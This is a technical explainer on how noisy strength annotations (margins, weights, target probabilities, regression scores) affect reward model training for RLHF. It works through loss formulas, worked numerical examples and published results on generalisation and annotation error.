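# Noisy extra annotations in reward model training: when they harm generalisation and when they help

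## Pairwise preferences and the annotations added to them

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the reward model has to learn its scores from judgements. An annotator usually compares two responses to the same prompt, and a direction label records only which one the annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model.

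Many datasets contain more than direction labels. Annotators may also have rated how much better the winner is, scored each response separately or written a critique, and the labelling software may have logged how long they took. Any supervision beyond the direction label is an extra annotation. Developers hope extra annotations will give them a better reward model from the same number of pairs. But these annotations have their own errors, and a reward model that fits those errors can rank new responses worse than one trained on direction labels alone.

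### What a direction label records

An annotator sees the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc?" with two answers side by side. The full answer is about 85 °C, with the explanation that air pressure is lower at the summit. The wrong answer is that water boils at 100 °C there, as it does everywhere. The annotator picks the full answer.

Annotators often pick a point on a graded scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale that runs from one response being much better, through a tie, to the other being much better, and an eight-point scale without a tie from Anthropic's early work. Most developers then discard the grades and keep only which response won. The winning response may still be incorrect, because the annotator only compares it with the alternative shown.

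The reward model reads the prompt with each answer and returns two scores. The score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one is the reward gap, written g below. Standard training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, which treats the logistic function of the gap, σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^−g), as the probability that an annotator makes the observed choice. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

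Bradley-Terry loss = −log σ(g)

Suppose the full answer scores 2 points above the wrong one. Then σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the reward model ranks them the wrong way round, with a gap of −2, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. For a single pair, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows, to 0.02 at a gap of 4 and lower still at 8. The need to fit other pairs limits the gap, as does the end of training.

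If the wrong answer is replaced with "About 85 °C" and no reason, most people would still prefer the full answer, but not by much. The direction label is the same, and so is the loss at any given gap. The data therefore don't record preference strength, meaning how much better the preferred response is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that the model in ordinary RLHF can then learn about strength only by generalising from one comparison to another.

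Repeated labels would help somewhat. If 88 of 100 annotators chose the full answer, the best-fitting reward gap would be 2. But collecting a hundred opinions on one pair is expensive, and the share of annotators who agree doesn't quite measure strength of preference. Everyone may prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, even if they all think the difference is small.

### Why developers want the strength as well

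One reason is that each pair then carries more information. Suppose annotators strongly prefer the full answer to the wrong one, and only weakly prefer it to the bare one. It follows that the bare answer beats the wrong answer, although nobody compared the two. Direction labels alone would leave their order open. Kaufmann and colleagues use this kind of inference to explain why strength could improve a reward model even where only the ranking matters.

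Their other reason concerns choices under uncertainty, such as the choice between a safe action that is always mediocre and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose the mediocre outcome is worth 0, the catastrophe is worth −10, and the risky action succeeds nine times in ten. If the good outcome is worth 1, the risky action has an expected value of −0.1, so the safe one is better. If the good outcome is worth 5, the risky action has an expected value of 3.5 and is better. The three outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases, so even perfectly accurate direction labels cannot settle the choice. A similar point applies to RLHF itself, because the training algorithm maximises average reward, which depends on the distances between rewards.

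Both arguments depend on the strength ratings being correct. If the annotator had swapped "strongly" and "weakly" in the example above, the inferred ranking of the bare answer and the wrong answer would be reversed.

### How an extra annotation enters training

The simplest use of a strength rating is as a margin, the amount by which the training loss asks the reward gap to exceed zero. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, introduced margins based on annotators' ratings. With m for the margin, the margin loss is

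margin loss = −log σ(g − m)

If the annotator rated the full answer "much better" and that rating carries a margin of 3, a reward gap of 2 gives a loss of 1.31, ten times the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The gap has to reach 5 before the loss falls back to 0.13.

A rating can instead serve as a weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the ordinary loss by the annotated strength:

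scaled loss = −m · log σ(g)

A pair with strength 3 then counts as if it appeared three times in the dataset. Wang and colleagues stress that, unlike the margin loss, this weighting assumes nothing about how far apart the two scores should be.

Target probabilities work differently. The developer translates the rating into a probability p that the preferred response really is the better one, and the loss charges the model for both possible outcomes in proportion:

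target-probability loss = −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log σ(−g)

Unlike the losses above, this one has a minimum for a single pair, at g = log(p/(1 − p)). A target of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.94 and a target of 0.65 to a gap of 0.62. A gap beyond that point increases the loss, so training shrinks it.

The choice between these losses matters even when the ratings are identical. The reward gap is 2 throughout the table. For the ratings "slightly better", "better" and "much better", the margins and weights are both 1, 2 and 3, and the target probabilities are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95.

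| Loss at a reward gap of 2 | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Margin | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Scaled | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Target probability | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

If a pair is rated "slightly better" and its reward gap is already 2, training with the margin loss still widens the gap, while training with the target probability narrows it towards 1.10.

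Where annotators score each response separately, developers can drop the pairs and train by regression. The reward model predicts the annotator's score s for a single response, and the loss is the squared error of its own score r:

regression loss = (r − s)²

Wang and colleagues fitted a regression to helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. If the full answer earned a 4 and the wrong answer a 1, the reward model is trained to reproduce both scores, and therefore the gap of 3 between them. Separate scores can also miss a preference that a direct comparison would catch, because two responses may both deserve a 3 even though annotators would favour one if asked to choose.

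The numbers in these formulas are mostly chosen by intuition. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that margins, weights and target probabilities are not based on a model of how people assign grades, and that there is no principled way to decide whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. They propose learning the thresholds that divide the reward gap g into grades from the data, together with the reward model. The probability of a grade is then σ(upper threshold − g) − σ(lower threshold − g). This avoids setting the numbers by hand, but it still applies the same thresholds to everyone's ratings.

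Annotators can order comparisons without giving numbers, by judging which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask annotators for this judgement directly and then use the reward gap of the weaker pair as the margin for the stronger one. They hold the weaker pair's gap fixed during each update because the model could otherwise lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference.

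Kaufmann and colleagues group comparisons and rank each group by strength of preference. For instance, they sort all of one annotator's comparisons from the quickest decision to the slowest, because quick decisions often go with strong preferences. They then add an artificial item with a gap g of zero at the bottom of each ranking. The loss is the negative log-probability of the ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks from the items still left, where each item's probability of being picked is proportional to e^g. A group with one comparison has one pick, with probability e^g/(e^g + 1) = σ(g), so the loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. Pairs with no strength signal can therefore sit in the same dataset as groups of one.

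Finally, the annotation can be text. A reward model can read a critique along with the response before scoring it, or it can learn to write one. Wang and colleagues used the ordinary next-word loss to train a model to produce the annotator's justification and then a verdict on which response was better. This method doesn't require choosing a margin, but an error in a written justification is harder to find than a wrong number.

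### Annotation errors and overfitting

A reward model overfits to an annotation when it reproduces the annotation's errors on the training pairs and ranks new pairs worse as a result. The natural baseline for an extra annotation is the same model trained on the same pairs with only direction labels.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give a simple account of where the pressure comes from. They consider scores for single responses and write ρ(x) for the probability that the annotation of input x is wrong. The expected training loss is then

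(1 − ρ(x)) · loss against the true value + ρ(x) · loss against wrong values

so lowering the total includes lowering the second part. Pan and colleagues conclude that ordinary training forces the model to memorise errors. The formula alone does not establish that much. Suppose one direction label in ten is wrong, at random, across many pairs like the full and wrong answers. A reward model that treats these pairs alike will settle on a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, which is smaller than it would be with clean labels but still points the right way. Memorising requires something further: a model flexible enough, or trained for long enough, to handle every pair as a case of its own. This is why, according to Lambert, most developers pass over the data only once when they train reward models. Even that rule is not firm. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that more than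 one pass can help.

Three faults should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. First, the direction label may be wrong, as when the annotator picks the answer that gives 100 °C. Pan and colleagues list fatigue, inattention and lack of expertise among the causes in human annotators, and hallucination where a language model does the judging. An automatic check led them to suspect between 1% and 48% of the annotations, depending on the dataset. Wrong direction labels also harm plain Bradley-Terry training, so they cannot by themselves explain why adding an annotation would make the results worse.

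Errors in preference strength can occur only when annotators also rate how much better the preferred answer is. For example, an annotator might correctly prefer the full answer to the wrong one but mark it "slightly better", perhaps because both answers looked short and tidy. The direction label is correct, but a loss that uses the strength rating would treat the factual error as a minor difference in taste.

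Annotators can also use the strength scale differently. Two people can agree on every direction label, and even on which preferences are stronger, while one says "much better" wherever the other says "better". Neither is mistaken, but a developer who pools their ratings and treats them as numbers on one scale introduces an error. Chittepu and colleagues cite this as a known weakness of rating scales. Response times have the same problem, since a slow reader is slow on easy pairs too. Comparing ratings only within one annotator's work removes the error if that annotator's scale stays constant, but it doesn't correct wrong direction labels.

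Any of these errors may be random or systematic. Random error averages out over many annotations, but systematic error remains however many a developer collects. Lambert's examples of systematic error include preferences for long answers, certain formatting and responses that open well. Systematic error is also harder to detect, because a reward model that has learned to favour length will do well on held-out pairs from its training source, where the same preference shaped the labels. Researchers therefore distinguish in-distribution accuracy, measured on such pairs, from out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on pairs from a different source.

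### DPO and the RewardBench tests

Some experiments on extra annotations do not train a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs with a cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The implicit reward of a response is β · log(π/π_ref), where π is the response's probability under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under the model that training started from, and β is a constant. Margins and weights therefore carry over to DPO unchanged.

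Many researchers measure out-of-distribution accuracy with *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a set of prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected response. The rejected response often has a checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. A reward model gets an item right when it scores the chosen response higher, so random guessing earns 50%. The main categories are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

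RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, most of them new and written by people. In most of its six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the random baseline to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

This kind of accuracy measures only which response the reward model scores higher. A reward model could get the size of every gap wrong and still score 100% on RewardBench, so a strength annotation can raise the result only by improving the ranking. RewardBench 2 has one exception, a domain called Ties, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" that have several equally good answers. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the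 spread among the correct ones.

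## How an error in a strength annotation reaches the learned reward

A mistaken strength rating lowers a reward model's RewardBench score only if it changes a ranking. It can do this by shifting the gap in reward that training converges to between two responses, even when annotations are plentiful. It can also do this when annotations are scarce, because a flexible model with only one rating for a pair fits the error in that rating.

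### The gap on which training settles

Suppose a large group of annotators compares the full Mont Blanc answer with the bare "About 85 °C", and a share p of them prefers the full one. Let g be the full answer's score minus the bare answer's. When a label favours the bare answer, the reward gap is −g, so the average Bradley-Terry loss has the same form as the target-probability loss, except that p is now the share of annotators who prefer the full answer.

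Each label for the full answer pushes the gap g up by σ(−g), and each label for the bare answer pushes it down by σ(g). These amounts are the sizes of the slopes of the labels' losses. Training settles where the total pushes balance, at p · σ(−g) = (1 − p) · σ(g), which again gives g = log(p/(1 − p)). If 55% of annotators prefer the full answer, the gap is 0.20.

Now put the same margin m on every label, whichever answer it favours. The balance becomes

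p · σ(m − g) = (1 − p) · σ(m + g)

Writing x for e^g turns this into a quadratic equation, with the solution

e^g = [2p − 1 + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(−2m))] / [2(1 − p)e^(−m)]

At m = 0 it reduces to p/(1 − p), as it should. Otherwise the gap is larger:

| Share preferring the first answer | Gap at m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 1.55 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.43 | 2.31 | 3.29 |
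| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 4.89 | 5.89 |

A reward gap of 1.55 corresponds to a preference probability of 82.5%. If annotators split 55 to 45 and all mark their preferred response "much better", the margin loss therefore trains the model to predict a clear preference where annotators were almost evenly divided.

Under the plain loss, at a gap of 0.20, each majority label pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.45, and each minority label pushes it narrower with a strength of 0.55. The stronger minority push offsets the majority's larger numbers and keeps the gap small. With a margin of 3, the pushes at the same gap are 0.94 and 0.96. Both are close to the maximum of 1, so the majority's larger numbers widen the gap until the majority push weakens enough to restore the balance. This happens at a gap of 1.55, where the majority push is 0.81 and the minority push is 0.99, because 55 majority labels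 × 0.81 equals 45 minority labels × 0.99. Once the margin is large, each further point of margin adds roughly a point to the gap.

If annotators on both sides of a pair mark the same margin, the majority's choice still gets the higher score. The margin can still reverse the ranking of a different pair, because each response has the same score in every pair it appears in. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer the full answer to the bare one, and 70% prefer it to the wrong answer that gives 100 °C, while the other 30% believe that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. Suppose also that everyone gets the strengths backwards, marking "much better" on the first pair (margin 3) and "slightly better" on the second (margin 1). The margin loss then puts the full answer 1.55 above the bare one and 1.43 above the wrong one, so the wrong answer scores 0.12 higher than the bare but correct one. With the same direction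 labels, the plain loss gives gaps of 0.20 and 0.85, so the bare answer scores 0.65 higher than the wrong one.

With accurate ratings, the margin loss would have done better than the plain one, at least by this measure. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to use "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't, and "slightly better" for a minor difference. Margins of 1 and 3 assigned this way give gaps of 0.37 and 3.29, so the bare answer beats the wrong one by 2.92.

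Random scatter in the ratings matters much less here. If annotators of the 55% pair pick margins of 1, 2 and 3 at random, the gap settles at 0.72, compared with 0.79 if they all pick 2. A pair distorts the ranking when its ratings are too high or too low on average compared with those of other pairs, and collecting more ratings from the same annotators doesn't fix that.

### Weights, and strengths that depend on the direction

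The scaled loss behaves differently because the rating multiplies the push without altering where it fades. Let w₁ be the average weight on labels for the first answer and w₂ the average weight on labels for the second. The balance is p · w₁ · σ(−g) = (1 − p) · w₂ · σ(g), and so

g = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(w₁/w₂)

If strength is independent of direction, the two averages are equal and the last term is zero. In the example with the backward ratings, the scaled loss gives the same gaps as the plain loss, 0.20 and 0.85, and keeps the same ranking.

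Uninformative weights do waste some data. By the usual survey formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², weights of 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers leave an estimate about as precise as one from 86% of the annotations. More extreme weights cost more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 1, 3 and 10, following an earlier reward model called INF-ORM, and if those were assigned at random the figure would be 59%. (That work calls its loss a Bradley-Terry loss "with margin", but the number multiplies the loss, so it is a scaled loss in the terms used here.)

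The problem is more serious when the strength annotators mark correlates with which answer they prefer. Suppose the 55% who prefer the full answer all mark "slightly better", while the 45% who prefer the bare one all mark "much better". With weights of 1 and 3, the reward gap becomes 0.20 − 1.10 = −0.90, and the scaled loss ranks the bare answer first. A developer who wants intensity of feeling to count may want this result. But if people who prefer short answers just use the top of the scale more readily, the ranking is an error, and adding annotators won't correct it. With these weights, a minority can overturn any majority smaller than 75%, and weights of 1 and 10 raise that limit to 91%.

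Margins of 1 and 3 on the same labels also reverse the ranking, but the learned gap is only −0.21. At a gap of zero, a margin of 1 gives a push of 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95, so these margins can reverse the ranking only when the majority is below about 57%. The scaled loss is therefore safer than the margin loss when rating errors are unrelated to direction, but more vulnerable when they are related.

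Target probabilities err in the opposite direction, by making the reward gap g too small. If a share p of the labels favours one answer and every label carries a target q for the answer it favours, training settles at σ(g) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For a 55% share, this is 54.5% with a target of 0.95 and 52.5% with a target of 0.75. The loss in effect discounts for disagreement twice, once because the labels conflict and again because each label is soft. A mistaken rating can shrink this gap too much or too little, but it can't make the gap larger than the plain loss would.

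### One annotation per pair

So far we have assumed that many annotators rate each pair, but a reward model usually trains on a single label and a single strength per pair. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings but merged them into one rounded number before training. The training data then lack the share p, so the model has to estimate it from the annotations on similar pairs.

A direction label amounts to a target probability of 1, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, so if the model could choose each reward gap separately, one label would send the gap to infinity. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows the consequence with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second a thousand times, which is enough to estimate that gap well, but they compare the first with the third only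 once. That single comparison favours the first response with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27, and in both cases the best-fitting gap is infinite. So in about a quarter of cases the fitted model ranks the third response above the other two, although its true reward is 0.

They prove two results related to this example. If the responses and the frequency of each comparison stay fixed as the data grow, the fitted rewards converge on the true ones. But for any dataset size above 500 comparisons and any chosen amount, there is a three-response problem in which the expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the best achievable loss by that amount with probability at least 0.09. The proof makes the rare comparison rarer as the dataset grows, so that it always occurs about once.

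Language-model data lie somewhere between these cases. Nearly every pair is unique, as in the bad case, but pairs resemble one another, so evidence from one bears on the next. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation of that kind with direction labels only. Its 300,000 labels came from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them contradicted the noiseless preference. The simulation drew each label only once, so a wrong label stayed wrong throughout training. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that the noise may need additional samples to average out. Having one label per pair therefore does not necessarily make a model memorise errors, even when a third of the labels are wrong, but this result is not evidence about errors biased in the same direction.

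A strength rating sets a margin that the loss subtracts from the reward gap between two responses. If the model could widen the gap without limit, a margin of 3 would make no difference. Strength errors matter because training stops early, and the ratings influence how far each gap has moved by then. At a gap of 2, the plain loss has a gradient of size σ(−2) = 0.12 with respect to the gap. With a margin of 3, the size is σ(1) = 0.73, about six times as large. If the annotator should have marked "slightly better", the mistaken margin puts this larger gradient on a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

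Suppose training moves a single pair's gap at a speed equal to the push. In the time the plain loss takes to raise the gap from 0 to 2, a loss with a margin of 1 raises it to 2.79 and one with a margin of 3 raises it to 4.40. Rating a slight preference as a strong one thus adds 1.61 to the gap. A scaled loss with a weight of 3 raises the gap to 3.14, since tripling a push that has almost faded adds little.

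An error in one pair's annotation affects scores on new data because training widens that pair's gap by changing parameters that also score other responses. In a linear model, which scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, each update is the push on the gap multiplied by the difference between the two responses' features. If the overrated winner uses bullet points and the loser doesn't, the weight on bullet points rises six times as fast at a gap of 2 as it would under the plain loss. Other overrated winners will have other incidental features, and over many pairs these updates largely cancel, unless annotators tend to mark "much better" when the winner has bullet points.

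Losses with a finite target limit how far a memorised error can stretch a gap, but the model still learns the error. Under the regression loss, a model that fits every score exactly also reproduces every mistake, so if an annotator gives the bare answer a 2 instead of a 3, its gap from the full answer becomes one point too wide. Afsharrad and colleagues replace fixed margins with learned thresholds, which don't supply a finite target on their own. They prove that once a model places every training pair in its annotated grade, it can always reduce the loss further by stretching the gaps and the thresholds together, so they add a penalty on large thresholds.

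Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for only one pass over the data, because more passes led to much higher validation loss and lower RewardBench scores. It is less clear that strength ratings make this worse. When Chittepu and colleagues gave four DPO variants a second pass, each lost roughly two points on RewardBench, and the variants that used strengths lost no more than the one without a margin. But their strengths came from the same scores as their direction labels, so the experiment did not test badly mistaken ratings.

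### The claim that the scaled loss resists annotation errors

Wang and colleagues favour the scaled loss partly because they expect it to withstand annotation errors better than either alternative. They calculate the three losses at several reward gaps, for pairs that annotators rated "slightly better" (strength 1) and "much better" (strength 3). At strength 1, the scaled loss equals the plain loss.

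| Reward gap | Plain, or scaled at strength 1 | Margin, strength 1 | Margin, strength 3 | Scaled, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

At a gap of 1 and strength 3, the margin loss is 2.13 even though the model ranks the pair correctly. They worry that such a high loss could push the model away from correct predictions. At a gap of −3 and strength 3, where the model is confident in the wrong ranking, the scaled loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss. They see this as an advantage of the scaled loss, because they think drastic mistakes should be penalised heavily.

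That reading assumes the annotation is correct. The bottom row also applies when the annotator chose the wrong answer and marked it "much better", and the model disagrees because it has learned better from other pairs. In that case, the model receives a penalty of 9.15 for being right. The gradient there has magnitude 1.00 under the margin loss, where it can never exceed 1, and 2.86 under the scaled loss.

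They argue that the scaled loss is robust because such cases are rare. Annotators make more errors when comparing responses of similar quality, since it is fairly obvious when one response is much better. The scaled loss puts more weight on strong preferences, so less of its total weight falls on wrong labels. They do not test this argument.

Weighting the loss by annotated strength puts a smaller share of the total weight on wrong labels than the plain loss does exactly when the average strength of the wrong labels is below the average strength of all labels. Some errors can fall on strong preferences, as long as a disproportionate share fall on slight ones.

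Simulated annotators often satisfy this by construction. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) draws on psychological models of judgement and sets the probability of a correct label to σ(βd), where d is the true difference in reward and β is the quality of annotation. At the default β of 1, the error rate is 27% at a difference of 1, 12% at 2 and 5% at 3. With equal numbers of pairs at each difference and accurate strength ratings of 1, 2 and 3, wrong labels make up 14.5% of the data and carry 10.8% of the weight in the scaled loss, a modest reduction. If the ratings were random, that share would go back to 14.5%. When data are plentiful, errors of this kind do no harm under the plain loss, because the model learns the size of the difference from their frequency, so any benefit from scaling would have to come in small samples.

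*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in 24% of HelpSteer2 examples, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This makes it hard to assume that a strong rating is reliable. It doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, because disagreement is not always error, the strengths in the 2024 analysis are differences between separately assigned scores, and Wang and colleagues removed the pairs with the widest disagreement before training.

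The scaled loss seems to tolerate an inflated strength on a correctly labelled pair better than the margin loss does, but the margin loss seems to better tolerate a wrong direction label with a strong rating. Consider a set of similar pairs, all rated 3, which the model ranks correctly with a gap of 3, and a few of which have wrong direction labels. Under the margin loss, each correct label exerts a push of 0.50 and each wrong one a push of 1.00, so two correct labels offset one wrong one. Under the scaled loss, the pushes are 0.14 and 2.86, so it takes about twenty. The margin loss keeps pushing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, which makes it exaggerate a 55% preference but also helps correct labels offset stray wrong ones. Wang and colleagues got better RewardBench results from the scaled loss, but their comparison can't separate its resistance to errors from its other effects.

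### A generalisation bound with margins in it

Chittepu and colleagues approach the matter from learning theory, with an upper limit on how often a model trained with the margin loss will misrank new pairs. They assume a linear reward, so the gap for a pair is w · ψ, where w is the vector of learned weights and ψ is the difference between the feature vectors of the preferred and rejected responses. No ψ is longer than R and w is no longer than Λ, which means that no gap can exceed ΛR. The training set has n independent pairs, and pair i has a margin mᵢ greater than zero. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every allowed w,

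share of new pairs misranked ≤ L/log 2 + (2ΛR/n) · √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n)

L is the average margin loss on the n training pairs. The loss on a pair is log 2 when its gap equals its margin, and larger when the gap falls short. Dividing L by log 2 therefore makes each pair that falls short contribute at least 1/n to the first term, so if a model misses the margin on half the pairs, the first term is at least 50%.

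The middle term measures how easily the model can fit chance patterns in the sample. It grows with the largest possible gap and with the sum of 1/mᵢ², which small margins dominate. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with margins of 1, changing one margin to 0.01 doubles the sum. If ΛR is 5, the middle term is 0.10 when all margins are 1. Changing a hundred of them to 0.01 raises it to about 1, and the bound then no longer rules out a model that misranks every pair. The last term allows for an unlucky sample and doesn't depend on the margins. It is 0.03 for 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05.

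Chittepu and colleagues use the middle term to explain why two ways of choosing which preferences to compare for strength gave different results. One way includes more weak preferences, and so more small margins. The model trained on those comparisons was more accurate on held-out pairs from the same source but less accurate on RewardBench. They suggest that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences.

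The bound fits that explanation but gives it little support, partly because smaller margins don't always make the bound worse. Suppose again that n is 10,000, ΛR is 5 and δ is 0.05, and that the model achieves the maximum gap of 5 on every training pair. With a margin of 0.5 on every pair, the bound on misranked pairs is 24%. Margins of 1 or 2 lower it to about 15%, but a margin of 3 raises it to 24% again, because the training loss rises faster than the middle term falls. As the margins approach zero, the bound goes to infinity. The plain Bradley-Terry loss has a margin of zero on every pair, so the theorem provides no guarantee for it, yet reward models trained with it generalise well enough to be useful. The same is true of the scheme that Meta tried in *Llama 2*, where the weakest grade had a margin of zero.

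The formula also doesn't include the accuracy of the margins. Shuffling them among the pairs leaves the sum of 1/mᵢ² unchanged. The bound gets worse only if the shuffled margins are harder for the model to reach, so wrong margins don't worsen it for a model flexible enough to reach them all. An annotator who inflates every rating even improves the middle term.

The theorem also assumes that new pairs come from the same source as the training pairs and are labelled in the same way. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the effect should be stronger on RewardBench because its data differ from the training data, but the proof doesn't establish this. Their method also departs from the theorem's assumptions. It takes its margins from the model during training, clips them to a range that includes zero, and uses the same preference in several comparisons, so the examples are not independent. They acknowledge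 that practical reward models are not linear and present the bound as intuition for their results, not as a guarantee.

An upper bound only limits how high the error rate can be, so a model trained on data with a bound of 30% may still make fewer mistakes than one trained on data with a bound of 15%. Showing that small or mistaken margins do harm would require a lower bound, like the one Zhu and colleagues prove for rare comparisons under the plain loss, or an experiment that changes only the margins.

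## When a noisy annotation still improves the estimate

An extra annotation can be much less accurate than the direction labels and still improve a reward model, as long as training doesn't rely on it too heavily. How much training can safely rely on it depends on how large the annotation's errors are and how far the direction labels already determine the estimate.

### Weighing an annotation against direction labels

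A small model makes this precise. It is only an illustration, since reward models don't literally average two estimates. Suppose the direction labels yield an estimate of a reward gap that is right on average and has variance v. An extra annotation yields a second estimate with independent errors. Its mean squared error A is its variance plus the square of its systematic error. A developer averages the two, with weight w on the annotation and 1 − w on the direction labels. The mean squared error of the average is

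(1 − w)² · v + w² · A

The direction labels alone have an error of v, so the annotation helps only if its weight w is below 2v/(v + A). The best weight is v/(v + A).

If v = 1 and A = 4, the annotation's error is four times as large as the original estimate's. Giving the annotation a weight of 0.2 cuts the estimate's error to 0.8, but a weight of 0.5 raises it to 1.25. Even with A = 40, a weight of 0.024 reduces the error by about 2%, so no fixed standard of accuracy separates useful annotations from harmful ones. In real training, the size of the margins or the spread of the target probabilities has a role like that of w, and developers often set it without knowing v or A.

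If the annotation has systematic error, whether it improves the estimate depends on the amount of data. Suppose each comparison supplies one direction estimate with variance 1 and one annotation with a squared error of 4, and the developer averages over all comparisons with w fixed at 0.2.

| Comparisons | Direction labels only | With annotation, all error random | With annotation, all error systematic |
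|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.166 |

If the error is random, the annotation keeps its 20% advantage regardless of the number of comparisons. If the error is systematic, the same weight makes the estimate about 17 times worse at a hundred comparisons, and the largest weight that still helps falls from 0.4 to 0.005.

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent, but annotators often give direction and strength in a single click. An annotator who believes that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, for example, will get both wrong. With v = 1 and A = 4, giving the extra annotation any positive weight no longer improves the estimate once the correlation between the errors reaches 0.5.

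A smaller squared error also doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 0.2 and the direction labels estimate it with a variance of 0.04. They rank the pair wrongly about 16% of the time. Adding an annotation with a squared error of 0.16 at the best weight, 0.2, reduces the estimate's squared error by a fifth, whether the annotation's error is random or constant. If the error is all random, wrong rankings fall to 13%, but if it is a constant 0.4 in favour of the worse response, they rise to 23%.

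### How much direction labels leave open

If n annotators compare the same pair and a share p prefers the first response, the variance of the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is roughly 1/(n · p(1 − p)) for large n. With a hundred annotators, the variance is 0.04 for a 55% share and 0.21 for a 95% share. Direction labels therefore measure the size of a large gap poorly, although they leave no real doubt about its sign. A strength rating adds the most information about the size of the gap on pairs whose ranking is already clear. It can still improve the ranking of other pairs that share a response with the rated pair.

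Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study how clear preferences reduce the cost of estimation error. They measure regret, the true reward lost by picking the response that the learned model scores highest instead of the best one. Their condition limits how often annotators are almost evenly split between the best response and an alternative. The share of prompts where the best response's chance of winning is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). A larger α means clearer preferences, with α = 0 as no restriction and α = 1 as the noiseless limit. They prove that

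regret ≤ constant · (squared error of the learned rewards)^(1/(3−2α))

Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 gives 0.22 at α = 0, 0.10 at α = 0.5 and 0.01 as α approaches 1. When preferences are clear, even a fairly inaccurate reward model picks the right response, so there are fewer mistakes for an extra annotation to correct.

### Grades that are right on average

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) give a condition under which graded labels are at least as good as direction labels by one theoretical measure. They convert each grade to a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and use it as the target probability in training. The condition is that, for every pair, the expected number equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Ordinary direction labels, coded as 1 and 0, meet this condition if the annotators are drawn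 at random from that population.

Suppose 70% of people prefer the full Mont Blanc answer to the bare one. If annotators can choose "better", "same" or "worse", the condition holds when 40% choose "better" and 60% choose "same", because 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The variance of a single label is then 0.06, compared with 0.21 for a direction label. Five grades worth 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 can reduce it to 0.02. These are best cases, and if 70% choose "better" and 30% choose "worse", the variance stays at 0.21 despite the middle option.

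The proof treats direction labels as graded labels with noise added. Replacing each grade with the result of a biased coin flip, so that a 0.8 becomes a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 otherwise, produces direction labels with the same average. Because the loss is linear in the target, this noise leaves the expected loss unchanged but makes the loss on a finite sample vary more. Liu and colleagues prove that using graded labels instead of direction labels never increases the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random patterns in the training data. A lower complexity reduces an upper bound on the error on new data, but not necessarily the error itself.

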